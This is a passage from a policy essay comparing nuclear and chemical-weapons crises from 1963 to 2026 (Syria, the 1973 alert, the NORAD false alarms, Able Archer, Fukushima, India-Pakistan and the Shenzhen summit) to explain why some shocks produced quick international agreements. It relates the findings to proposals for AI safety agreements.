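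Unlike the quick deals of 1963 and 1991, the Syria deal gave inspectors an "immediate and unfettered right" to visit any site. Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections helps explain the difference. The United States and Russia had to agree on access to Syria, and neither had to open its own bases. Syria bore the whole risk of exposure and accepted the deal under threat of attack. The case is therefore a poor guide to how quickly two rivals could agree to inspect each other.

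### Removal and the stocks Syria hid

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The two governments planned to ship as much as possible abroad, because destroying it in Syria during a civil war would have been slow and dangerous. The last declared chemicals left Syria on 23 June 2014, a week before the end of the target period. The OPCW announced in January 2016 that all the declared chemicals had been destroyed.

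OPCW specialists kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration, including traces of undeclared nerve agents, and the government amended its account repeatedly. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible. They also found that its forces had dropped chlorine on towns in 2014 and 2015. Chlorine has many civilian uses, so removing the declared stockpile could not have ended such attacks.

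The right to visit any site is of limited use when inspectors do not know where to look. Enforcement was also weak. According to RFE/RL, Kerry had said that if Syria disobeyed, the United States and Russia would seek a Security Council resolution that could authorise military action. But that required another vote, and in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over Syria's use of chemical weapons. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. Inspectors got willing help in searching for what remained only after Assad's government fell in December 2024.

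The plan still removed a very large stockpile from a war zone in nine months. Its speed probably contributed little to the later problems, since a government determined to hide weapons could also have done so during longer talks.

### Why two other nuclear accidents led to no treaty

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island. Around 140,000 people left the area, but the plant released very little radiation, and none of it did measurable harm abroad. The Option Space concludes that the accident exposed failures the United States could fix at home, but no gap in international law.

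The second part of that conclusion is doubtful. In a 1982 IAEA survey, 44 of 56 countries said they might need outside help with a major radiation accident, and the United States was already proposing a treaty to organise such help. Other governments saw the need, but without fallout on their own territory they were content with advice rather than a treaty. The IAEA also began sending expert teams to review plants on request, and extended a system for sharing reports of reactor incidents to all its members. In 1985 American officials were still reluctant to join that system because they feared the Soviet Union would take information and give little back.

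Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but it led to the guidelines that diplomats turned into law seven years after the accident. That effect was not yet visible in 1985.

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. The accident received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale of nuclear accidents. The IAEA's members responded within six months with a non-binding action plan. They already had treaties on warning and assistance, which were the easiest rules to agree on. Wind also carried most of the radioactive material out over the Pacific rather than across neighbouring countries.

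Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to make governments upgrade existing plants as well as set standards for new ones. A conference considered the amendment in February 2015, almost four years after the Fukushima accident. The United States and Russia, which both ran many older reactors, opposed it, and the parties adopted a declaration of principles instead.

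## Why did other nuclear near misses produce no agreement?

After Cuba, several other nuclear scares led to no quick agreement on preventing the next one. American forces went on alert around the world in October 1973, and American computers falsely reported Soviet attacks in 1979 and 1980. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and six weeks later a NATO exercise may have frightened Soviet leaders. Secrecy explains only some of these failures to reach agreement, since the press reported the 1973 and 1979–80 scares within days. More often, one government was worried and the other was not, or one of them thought it had come out ahead.

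### The October 1973 alert

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. By the last week of the month, Israel was winning and had trapped Egypt's Third Army despite a ceasefire that Washington and Moscow had arranged. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested over the hotline. On 24 October he wrote to President Nixon proposing that the two countries enforce the ceasefire together, and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone.

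That night Kissinger and the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, put American forces on DEFCON 3, the middle of a five-level scale of readiness. According to the National Security Archive, they wanted to deter Soviet intervention. American intelligence also suspected a Soviet ship of carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt, according to declassified CIA briefings reported by JTA, a Jewish news agency. The White House could not keep the alert secret, and the *New York Times* soon explained to readers what a DEFCON was. America's NATO allies complained that nobody had warned them.

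Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, blames the 1973 crisis on bad crisis management rather than Soviet aggression. Washington had contributed to it, because Kissinger had secretly let Israel know that it could breach the ceasefire, according to the National Security Archive's *Kissinger Gave Green Light for Israeli Offensive Violating 1973 Cease-Fire* (2003).

The crisis quickly led to an agreement about the war in the Middle East. On 25 October the UN Security Council voted to send peacekeepers, and by January Egypt and Israel had agreed to separate their armies. But the United States and the Soviet Union adopted no new rules about alerts. In June 1973 they had promised to consult each other urgently whenever nuclear war seemed possible, and four months later the United States raised its alert level without first consulting the Soviet Union. Kissinger also had little reason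 to want limits on alerts, because he believed the war had left the United States in a "central position" in the region and the Soviets "defeated".

Arms control talks continued throughout. On 3 July 1974, a little over eight months after the alert, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Experts had negotiated it in only about a month, and the gap between alert and treaty was slightly shorter than the one between the Cuban crisis and the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But the treaty grew out of preparations for a summit and had nothing to do with alerts or the Middle East. An agreement signed within a year of a scare is therefore not necessarily a result of it.

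The United States and the Soviet Union also signed a protocol on 30 September 1976 on how to notify each other immediately of nuclear incidents. It apparently stayed secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The protocol implemented a 1971 agreement, so it probably owed little to the 1973 alert. Still, governments may have responded to other scares in ways that are not yet public.

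### The North American false alarms of 1979–80

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A warning system had given a false alarm of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to spend the four or five minutes before the missile was due to land.

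A more serious alarm followed on 9 November at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Software that simulated a Soviet attack for a computer test somehow reached the live warning displays, which showed 1,400 missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD launched ten fighters. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war also took off, though the president was not on board.

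The story was in the newspapers by 11 November, and three days later Brezhnev sent Carter a private message calling the mistake "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was most worried by reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about the warning. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces the American argument over how to answer. The Pentagon drafted a reply calling Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable", which Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought gratuitously insulting. In a memo of 16 November he wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He also asked whether Americans would not worry about a similar Soviet mistake.

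Shulman lost the argument partly because the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, accidentally approved the harsher version and did not want to reopen the question. A mid-level official delivered the reply on 4 December. The Soviets answered that they had not meant to start a polemic and had acted from "profound and natural concern".

Brezhnev's complaint, like the American paper of December 1962 that led to the hotline, was about war by accident. Washington treated the complaint mainly as propaganda. NATO was about to decide whether to put new American missiles in Western Europe, and the State Department was briefing allies in case Moscow used the false alarm to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons. Admitting that Brezhnev had a point could have helped opponents of the missiles. At the end of December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and in January Carter asked the Senate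 to put off voting on SALT II, the treaty on long-range weapons that he and Brezhnev had signed in June.

NORAD's computers produced three more false warnings, on 28 May and on 3 and 6 June 1980. Routine messages reported "000" missiles launched, but a faulty chip worth 46 cents apparently replaced some zeros with twos. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. During one of the alarms, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. and eventually told him that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. A note in which Odom called that night's warning conference "eerie" fits the later date better.

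Gromyko and Dobrynin both raised the June alarms with American officials. The new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, told Dobrynin that there was no danger of war because people checked the computers' warnings. But Harold Brown, by then defense secretary, privately told Carter to expect another false alert some day, and reported that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again.

The United States responded by repairing its own system. NORAD got a separate computer for tests, which it had requested before November 1979 but been refused for lack of money. NORAD's commander now had to judge that the country was under attack before forces could go beyond basic precautions. Neither step needed Soviet consent, and a joint inquiry would have shown a rival how the warning system worked. The two countries had also promised in 1971 to tell each other at once if their warning systems detected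 unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war, and they added nothing to that promise in the two years after the alarms.

### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. On 26 September the Soviet Union's year-old satellite warning system reported incoming American missiles, five of them according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reasoned that a real attack would be far larger and reported a false alarm.

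Miles points out in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the General Staff in Moscow accepted Petrov's judgement straight away. He thinks this suggests that Soviet commanders did not seriously expect an American attack, since frightened men would have argued. They kept the alarm secret until the 1990s, so it could not have led to an agreement, because the United States did not know about it.

### How frightened was Moscow by Able Archer?

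NATO held the Able Archer exercise every year to rehearse how it would order the use of nuclear weapons. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet troops crossed into West Germany and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually answered with an all-out nuclear attack. The exercise took place mostly in command posts and ended on 11 November. The White House kept President Reagan and the Joint Chiefs out of it to avoid alarming the Soviets.

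The claim that it alarmed them anyway first came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He said that KGB headquarters had sent urgent telegrams suggesting that preparations for a nuclear attack might have begun. Other evidence does not depend on him. Leonard Perroots, an American general responsible for air force intelligence in Europe, later reported that a Soviet air army had gone on an alert that "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He had advised against raising American readiness in return, and in 1989 he asked what might have happened if he had advised raising it.

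The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence for the White House, interviewed more than 75 people and concluded in 1990 that the Soviets had been "genuinely worried" and that some of their forces appeared to have prepared to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. The National Security Archive (2025) adds that an article in a confidential Soviet military journal complained in February 1984 that NATO's latest exercises were hard to tell from real preparations for war. NATO had also changed its procedures and message formats that year, which made the exercise look less routine.

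Miles used East German, Czechoslovak and some Soviet records and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real intentions. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear communications and thought they would recognise a genuine order to fire. Miles's best evidence is that the Warsaw Pact ended its own alert on 9 November, the day the exercise turned to nuclear weapons. Leaders who feared a disguised attack would hardly have ended the alert then.

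The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, discussed domestic matters at its next meeting, and Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came up. Miles also doubts the importance of RYaN, the Soviet intelligence project for detecting preparations for a surprise attack, which many accounts blame for the scare. RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and its designers did not settle on their list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The signs drew on such things as blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock.

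Neither case is complete. Most of the relevant Soviet files remain closed, so Miles relies heavily on allied archives and on retired officials who may not want to admit to panic. The advisory board relied on Western intelligence and on interviews with American and British officials, who could only infer what Moscow thought. The evidence on both sides is compatible with air force commanders in Germany and Poland being nervous while leaders in Moscow were much calmer. It is good evidence that some Soviet units prepared their weapons, but it does little to show that anyone in the Politburo considered striking first.

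Washington's beliefs about Soviet fears of war mattered as much to the chances of an agreement as the fears themselves. In May 1984 an official American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war, and a government that believed this had little reason to seek an agreement quickly.

### What came after 1983

Reagan was less sure than his intelligence agencies. On 18 November, a week after the exercise ended, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He and the secretary of state, George Shultz, were discussing how to open new channels to Moscow. On 16 January 1984 he gave a speech calling for dialogue and stressing both countries' interest in avoiding war, a clear change from his "evil empire" speech of March 1983.

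It is unclear how much Able Archer contributed to the change. The diary entry does not mention the exercise. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, had been passing him Gordievsky's reports, but later recalled that Reagan thought Soviet fear was either paranoia or a bluff, and best ignored either way. McFarlane's recollection seems to conflict with the diary. Reagan had also just seen *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that left him "greatly depressed", and The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* notes that he received his first briefing on American nuclear war plans around the same time. In March 1984 he was still asking his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States, according to the National Security Archive.

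By then he had few talks in which to act on his concern. The Soviets had walked out of talks on medium-range missiles on 23 November 1983, after the West German parliament voted to accept new American missiles. They also let the talks on long-range weapons lapse in December. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had not appeared in public since August and died in February 1984. His successor, Konstantin Chernenko, was also ill and died thirteen months later.

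People sometimes credit the scare with agreements that came later. The table shows how long each took and when someone first proposed it.

| Measure | Agreed | First proposed | Time since Able Archer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fax machines for the hotline | July 1984 | May 1983 | 8 months |
| Advance notice of large military exercises in Europe | September 1986 | Weaker version adopted in 1975 | Nearly 3 years |
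| Nuclear risk reduction centres | September 1987 | Early 1980s | Nearly 4 years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | December 1987 | November 1981 | 4 years |

All four ideas predate the exercise, so the scare cannot have inspired the fax machines, though it may have helped the two governments finish that agreement while most other talks were suspended. The Arms Control Association explains that the risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow send the notifications that arms control agreements require, while the hotline is reserved for the leaders. American senators had promoted the idea of such centres for years before Reagan and Gorbachev took it up at their first summit in 1985.

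The 1986 rules on exercises came closest to addressing the problem that Able Archer had exposed. By March 1984, some American officials already thought it wise to warn Moscow of future nuclear exercises. But the rules applied only to manoeuvres involving at least 13,000 troops, so they would not have covered an exercise held mostly in command posts.

The missile treaty has the weakest link to Able Archer. Reagan had proposed eliminating the missiles in 1981, but agreement became possible only after Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and accepted inspections. E-International Relations, a website for international relations students, credits the treaty to European peace movements and the change of Soviet leadership. Reagan's new tone may have made him readier to respond when Gorbachev took power. If so, the scare affected the treaty only through Reagan's thinking, and only after two Soviet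 leaders had died.

### India and Pakistan since May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the two countries' shared rivers. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan, and the two nuclear-armed states fought for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire.

News coverage of their relations up to late November 2026 reports no new measure to reduce the risk of war. There have been only informal talks. In June 2026 former diplomats, retired officers and politicians from both countries met in Colombo, Sri Lanka, to discuss better communication in a crisis. Yousaf (2026), in *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue*, reports that foreign ministry officials also attended, which was unusual for such meetings. A retired diplomat who had been at earlier rounds said the general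 view was that the Indian government was not ready to act.

The water treaty was still suspended that month, according to *What's Driving India-Pakistan's Track-II Talks After Operation Sindoor* (Singh, 2026). In November a Pakistani minister said in New Delhi that his government would discuss the treaty if India invited it to, but that it had received no invitation (*India urged to choose talks over provocation*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

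Eighteen months may be too short a period to judge whether a crisis will lead to an agreement. India and Pakistan agreed to a nuclear hotline between their foreign ministries in June 2004, two years after a long military standoff. They agreed to a "terror hotline" in 2011, more than two years after the attacks on Mumbai. But relations had improved before the 2004 agreement. In September 2026 the former Indian foreign secretary Nirupama Rao described relations as perhaps colder than at almost any time since 1947, in The Straits Times' *India-Pakistan ties* (2026). Global Southasia's *Beneath the rhetoric, India and Pakistan find room for cooperation* (2026) describes a debate among Indians that month over whether to reopen dialogue with Pakistan at all.

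A direct line between the authorities that control their nuclear weapons is easy to imagine, but as of 2020 India and Pakistan did not have one. Chaudhry (2026), in *How do Pakistan and India go from conflict to dialogue?*, sees an urgent need for ways to defuse tension during crises. The two countries may lack the fear needed to reach an agreement. Global Southasia's *Southasia remains the world’s likeliest nuclear flashpoint* (2026) warns of growing overconfidence in the region and contrasts it with the caution that Washington and Moscow learned in the Cold War.

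### Which explanations hold up

Secrecy fully explains the lack of an agreement only in the case of the Petrov alarm. It also hid much of what happened around Able Archer, including from officials who might have proposed a remedy. But the 1973 alert and the 2025 fighting were public knowledge, and Brezhnev knew enough about the 1979 alarm to complain within a week.

Political weakness or illness among leaders is a less convincing explanation than it first appears. Nixon was already deep in the Watergate scandal during the 1973 alert, yet he signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty five weeks before he resigned. Gorbachev was losing control of his country when he answered Bush in 1991. Andropov's illness probably did delay any reply to Reagan, but the Soviet government still concluded a small deal, the hotline agreement of July 1984, under his successor, who was also dying. That agreement also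 suggests that the collapse of the missile talks did not rule out modest measures. In 1973 the talks were going well and still produced nothing about alerts.

The lack of a suitable measure to agree on explains more. Kissinger had used the 1973 alert as a signal and would not have wanted to give up that option, and engineers could fix the faults of 1979–80 without involving Moscow. It explains 1983 less well, because proposals for crisis centres and better notice of exercises already existed.

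The explanation that only one side was afraid fits more of the cases. Brezhnev worried about American computers while the Pentagon composed an insulting reply, and in 1984 American analysts concluded that Moscow was not really afraid. In October 1962, by contrast, the same events frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and each knew the other was afraid. The 1973 alert and the 2025 fighting also suggest that a government that thinks it won a confrontation has less reason to prevent the next one. Five episodes are too few to prove this, and the Indian and Pakistani governments may still reach some agreement.

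## Which conditions explain the speed?

No single condition separates the scares that led to quick agreements from those that did not. Five measures followed a shock within months: the hotline, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the 1991 initiatives, the Chernobyl conventions and the deal on Syria's chemical weapons. After six other scares, governments adopted no comparable measure in that time. The table compares seven possible explanations across all eleven cases. It leaves out the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 because Moscow kept it secret.

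For a scare that produced no agreement, the entries describe the measure that governments could most easily have adopted. For 1973, that measure is a rule about consulting before nuclear alerts. For 1979–80, it is a rule about reporting false alarms, and for 1983, advance notice of nuclear exercises. For the reactor accidents, the measures are the American plan for a treaty on emergency help and the later Swiss amendment on upgrading old plants. For India and Pakistan, the measure is a direct line between the authorities that control their nuclear weapons.

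| Case | Quick agreement | Shared public fear | Ready text or institution | Narrow scope | No need for inspections | Leaders in direct contact | Few parties | Side benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None obvious |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Isolating China, restraining West Germany |
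| Initiatives, 1991 | Yes | In part, mostly among officials | In part | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Savings, support for Gorbachev |
| Chernobyl conventions, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Syria, 2013 | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes | No | Through ministers | Yes | Russia averted American strikes |
| Nuclear alert, 1973 | No | In part | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None obvious |
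| False alarms, 1979–80 | No | Mainly Soviet | In part | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes | None obvious |
| Able Archer, 1983 | No | Disputed | In part | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes | None obvious |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Mainly American | In part | Yes | Yes | No | No | None obvious |
| Fukushima, 2011 | No | Yes | In part | No | Yes | No | No | None obvious |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | No | Unclear | In part | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None obvious |

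A condition required for quick agreement should be present in all five successes, and one that is enough by itself should be absent from all six failures. Four of the seven conditions are not required, because each was missing from at least one success. Experts from 62 countries wrote the Chernobyl conventions without a summit, so neither a small group nor direct contact between leaders is essential. The Syrian deal relied on inspectors, so quick agreement doesn't depend on avoiding inspections. The hotline brought neither side an obvious benefit beyond the line itself, so such a benefit isn't essential either.

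Narrow scope does better on the first test but fails the second, because nobody adopted a rule about alerts or false alarms, which would have been about as narrow as the hotline.

Groundwork also fails the second test. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Do more nukes really mean more nuclear crises?* (2015) points out that Washington and Moscow signed two major arms treaties in 1972 and put their nuclear forces on alert the following year. In November 1983 they were negotiating over both medium-range and long-range missiles. These talks may have prepared the wrong thing, since a treaty about numbers of missiles does little about alerts or exercises. But governments have also failed to adopt drafts on the right subject. The Soviet Union turned down the partial test ban in 1962, and before Chernobyl the American plan for emergency help had led only to guidelines.

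Shared fear fits the cases best. It was at least partly present in every success, and in most of the failures one side was much less worried than the other. The clearest exception is Fukushima, which alarmed people around the world but came after governments had already adopted the easiest rules. Shared fear may also fit partly because historians infer how frightened leaders were from what they did next. Side benefits may likewise seem more common in the successes because scholars have looked harder for them there. They have spent decades studying Khrushchev's motives for signing the test ban, but few have asked what Brezhnev might have gained from a rule on alerts that was never written.

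Even a promising combination of conditions (shared fear, a ready text or institution, and a narrow scope) doesn't cleanly separate the successes from the other cases. If "in part" counts as yes, all five successes meet the three conditions, but so does the 1973 alert. If it counts as no, the alert is excluded, but so are two of the successes, Syria and the 1991 initiatives. There are also too few cases to test combinations thoroughly, since seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways and eleven cases can cover at most eleven of them.

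### What governments had to give up

The table has no column for the value of what each side gave up. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, treat that value as the most important influence on whether states want a limit. They weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising states think it is. They then ask whether a limit is feasible, which depends on a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, whether states can comply and check that others do, and how many states must agree. They build on work by Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who each compiled a longer list of factors and agree that a weapon's effectiveness arguably matters most.

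Scharre and Lamberth set out to explain whether limits hold, not how quickly governments agree to them, but military value also helps explain the speed. In the five quick agreements, governments gave up little that they still valued and could not replace. By contrast, a rule on alerts would have taken away a signal Kissinger had just used, and the Swiss amendment would have required expensive work on old American and Russian reactors.

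The small sacrifice required doesn't fully explain the speed either. Giving earlier notice of nuclear exercises would have required little sacrifice in 1983, and so would setting up a line between the Indian and Pakistani nuclear authorities today. Requiring little sacrifice probably makes a quick agreement possible but doesn't give anyone a reason to conclude it.

### The warning-shot study

The Option Space examined a similar question for people who expect a serious AI incident to bring governments together. It calls such an incident a warning shot, an event that makes an extreme future risk believable without itself being a global catastrophe. Its main cases are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19. From these it derives five conditions that make an international agreement more likely:

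- an existing institution with technical expertise and the standing to convene governments
- clear evidence of what caused the event
- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives that favour cooperation
- solutions that governments can adopt quickly

The ozone case is its best evidence that preparation speeds agreement. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and for about ten years industry lobbied successfully against regulation. When scientists reported the Antarctic hole in 1985, the UN Environment Programme already had a framework for negotiations. The manufacturer DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and came to support regulation. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 13 years after the hypothesis and two years after scientists reported the hole.

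COVID-19 crossed every border, and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments took much longer to agree on a treaty. They decided to negotiate one in December 2021 and finished it in 2025, without the United States and without any direct means of enforcement. The Option Space attributes the delay to rivalry between governments and the dispute over where the virus came from. The much smaller SARS outbreak of 2003 led to stronger international reporting rules in 2005. The essay gives that result less weight because governments revised existing rules instead of writing a new treaty, but the Chernobyl conventions also turned existing guidance into law.

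The five conditions fit the nuclear cases less well. The Cuban crisis and the Moscow coup did little direct harm across borders, and the victims at Ghouta were inside Syria. Fallout from nuclear tests did cross borders, but it had been doing so for years before the missile crisis. The superpowers shared a danger in 1962, and this seems to have been as effective as actual damage. They also blamed each other for the crisis and still reached two agreements. The condition about political incentives nearly restates the result, since governments whose incentives favour cooperation are very likely to cooperate.

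The Option Space acknowledges that its conditions overlap and depend on the politics of the moment, and it presents them as a rough guide rather than a way to predict events.

### Famous cases and missing ones

The essay's cases are well documented and varied in outcome, but The Option Space also chose them because people often cite them in debates about AI, and people tend to cite events that had consequences. Suppose governments responded to five of 100 serious scares with a quick agreement. If everyone remembers those five but only ten of the others, agreements will appear to follow a third of scares, when the true figure is one in twenty. The eleven cases in the table have the same bias, so we can't use their five successes to estimate how often a future shock would lead to an agreement.

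Comparing conditions is safer than estimating odds only if the recorded failures are typical, and they probably aren't. Scares that frightened few people, or that officials hid, are the least likely to have left a record. If most of the missing failures involved little shared fear, a complete list would make fear look more important than it does here. The list may also be missing quiet successes, like the 1976 protocol on nuclear incidents, which was long kept secret.

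More research can only partly fix this. Bennett, in a study of what history can teach about nuclear risk, compares nuclear close calls to space shuttle flights and crashes. There have been too few of either to estimate with any confidence how likely the next disaster is.

Selecting cases that began with a shock also leaves out agreements reached without one. The Option Space mentions that governments negotiated the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties before any major disaster, and that the treaty banning landmines took 14 months. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 took about a month of expert talks. Showing that a shock speeds up diplomacy requires comparing the shock-driven agreements with these.

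The expected delay also depends heavily on which precedents people choose. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* drew on five groups of precedents to estimate that governments would need about four years, with a likely range of two to eight, to get from serious alarm about AI to a signed agreement. That estimate assumes that fear would make them negotiate unusually quickly. All five successes in the table took less than a year, but they were chosen because they were quick.

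### Shock, preparation or leaders

The most familiar explanation is that a shock creates the will to agree. Not Even Past's *Crises as Catalysts* credits the Cuban crisis with prompting a decade of arms control. Kalanyos, in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, studied the Soviet false alarm and Able Archer and found that surviving a near miss by luck can make decision-makers more careful. But the effect may be slow. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, write that the centres the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987 were shaped by several close calls over the preceding decades. Shocks that build up over decades can explain why governments eventually act, but not why they sometimes act within months.

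Chernobyl is the best evidence for this reading. Governments turned guidelines into treaties within months of the accident, although little else had changed. The evidence is imperfect because Gorbachev was also beginning to allow more openness, which The Option Space counts among the favourable conditions.

Another explanation is that preparation makes quick agreement possible, and a shock affects only when governments use that preparation. ADST explains the short Moscow talks of 1963 this way, as the product of nearly a decade of deliberation. This is a convincing account of why the talks were short, but it explains less well why the two sides were still stuck in the months before, when the drafts were ready.

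Sarah Bidgood, who studies the history of arms control, gives the most weight to what leaders already believed. In *A New Nuclear Arms Race Is a Real Possibility* (2022), she argued that the link between the missile crisis and the treaties of the 1960s was less direct than it looks. In *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control?* (2024), she found that the evidence does not support the common belief that nuclear crises teach leaders the value of restraint. Leaders who pursued arms control after a crisis had generally believed in it beforehand. Kennedy was already a strong supporter, and the Cuban crisis gave him an opportunity to act. A president who trusts mainly in deterrence might respond to the same scare by building more weapons.

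Bidgood's argument explains why similar scares had different results, but a leader's long-held belief cannot explain why an agreement came in a particular month. Kennedy wanted a test ban in 1961 and did not get one until Khrushchev changed his terms. Bush is a harder case for Bidgood's argument because he took up most of the old proposals on short-range weapons only after the coup.

In *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World* (2025), Bidgood also cites Kennedy's June 1963 promise not to test in the atmosphere as proof that a determined leader has a lot of freedom. The promise was less daring than it sounds, because the United States had no new atmospheric test series ready and Khrushchev had already agreed to talks.

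These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different intervals. Preparation explains most of the difference between final talks that last eleven days and ones that last several years. A shock best explains the timing in 1986 and 1991. Leaders' political calculations explain the nine months between the missile crisis and the test ban better than either preparation or shock does.

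### The Shenzhen summit of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, with nuclear weapons on the agenda. It was the first such three-way meeting of American, Chinese and Russian leaders. If contact between leaders and a small number of parties were enough for a quick agreement, this was a good opportunity to reach one.

Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of the three leaders' agreement, which has four short points. Three concern UN reform, the supply of petroleum products, and limits on the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit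 with no major deal*, notes that the declaration contains no arms reductions or timetable for negotiations.

Little of it was new. The sentence about nuclear war dates from 1985, and the same three countries had endorsed it with Britain and France in January 2022. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that those five powers have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

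The three governments had done very little to prepare a text. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, had expired in February. Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits while they worked out a replacement, and no arms control negotiations were under way. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), China and the United States had last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. Washington had broken off its strategic talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine.

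Officials had been in touch that autumn, mostly about nuclear testing. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that the five powers met in New York in the week of 5 October and that American and Chinese officials had been talking quietly. In May the United States, Britain and France had proposed talks on better ways to monitor nuclear tests. But on 8 October, at a public event in New York, Christopher Yeaw of the State Department repeated the accusation that China had secretly tested a weapon in 2020. Several diplomats called his presentation confrontational.

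The leaders at the summit therefore seem to have had nothing ready to sign, and they were more willing to meet than to accept limits. On the morning of the summit, Trump said that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons first, and that this would be hard for him. Abdalla (2026) reported the next day, in *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision*, that Trump had cast doubt on cutting the American arsenal at all. China has less reason to accept a limit because it has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains. However, Xi left out his government's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

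The leaders also passed over at least one modest measure that would have been easy to prepare. The day before they met, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) suggested that the United States and China begin talks on warning each other before they test ballistic missiles. Russia already has such agreements with both countries, so the drafters would have had two models to copy. The agreement would cover a narrow subject between two parties, and each side could detect the other's launches itself. China had tested a missile over the Pacific only that July.

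No sudden scare preceded the summit either, although nuclear dangers had been growing for years. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that nuclear-armed states are responding to those dangers by investing in deterrence rather than cooperation, which is the reaction Bidgood warned about. Shenzhen had neither a shock nor a text, so we cannot tell from it which mattered more. It is better evidence that direct contact among three leaders is not enough to produce an arms control agreement.

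The promised dialogue may still produce something. If Washington and Beijing agree on launch warnings within the next year or so, they will have done it without a crisis. If they agree only after one of them mistakes a missile test for an attack, that will strengthen the case that shocks matter, because they already had examples to copy.

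## What have governments agreed on AI after past shocks?

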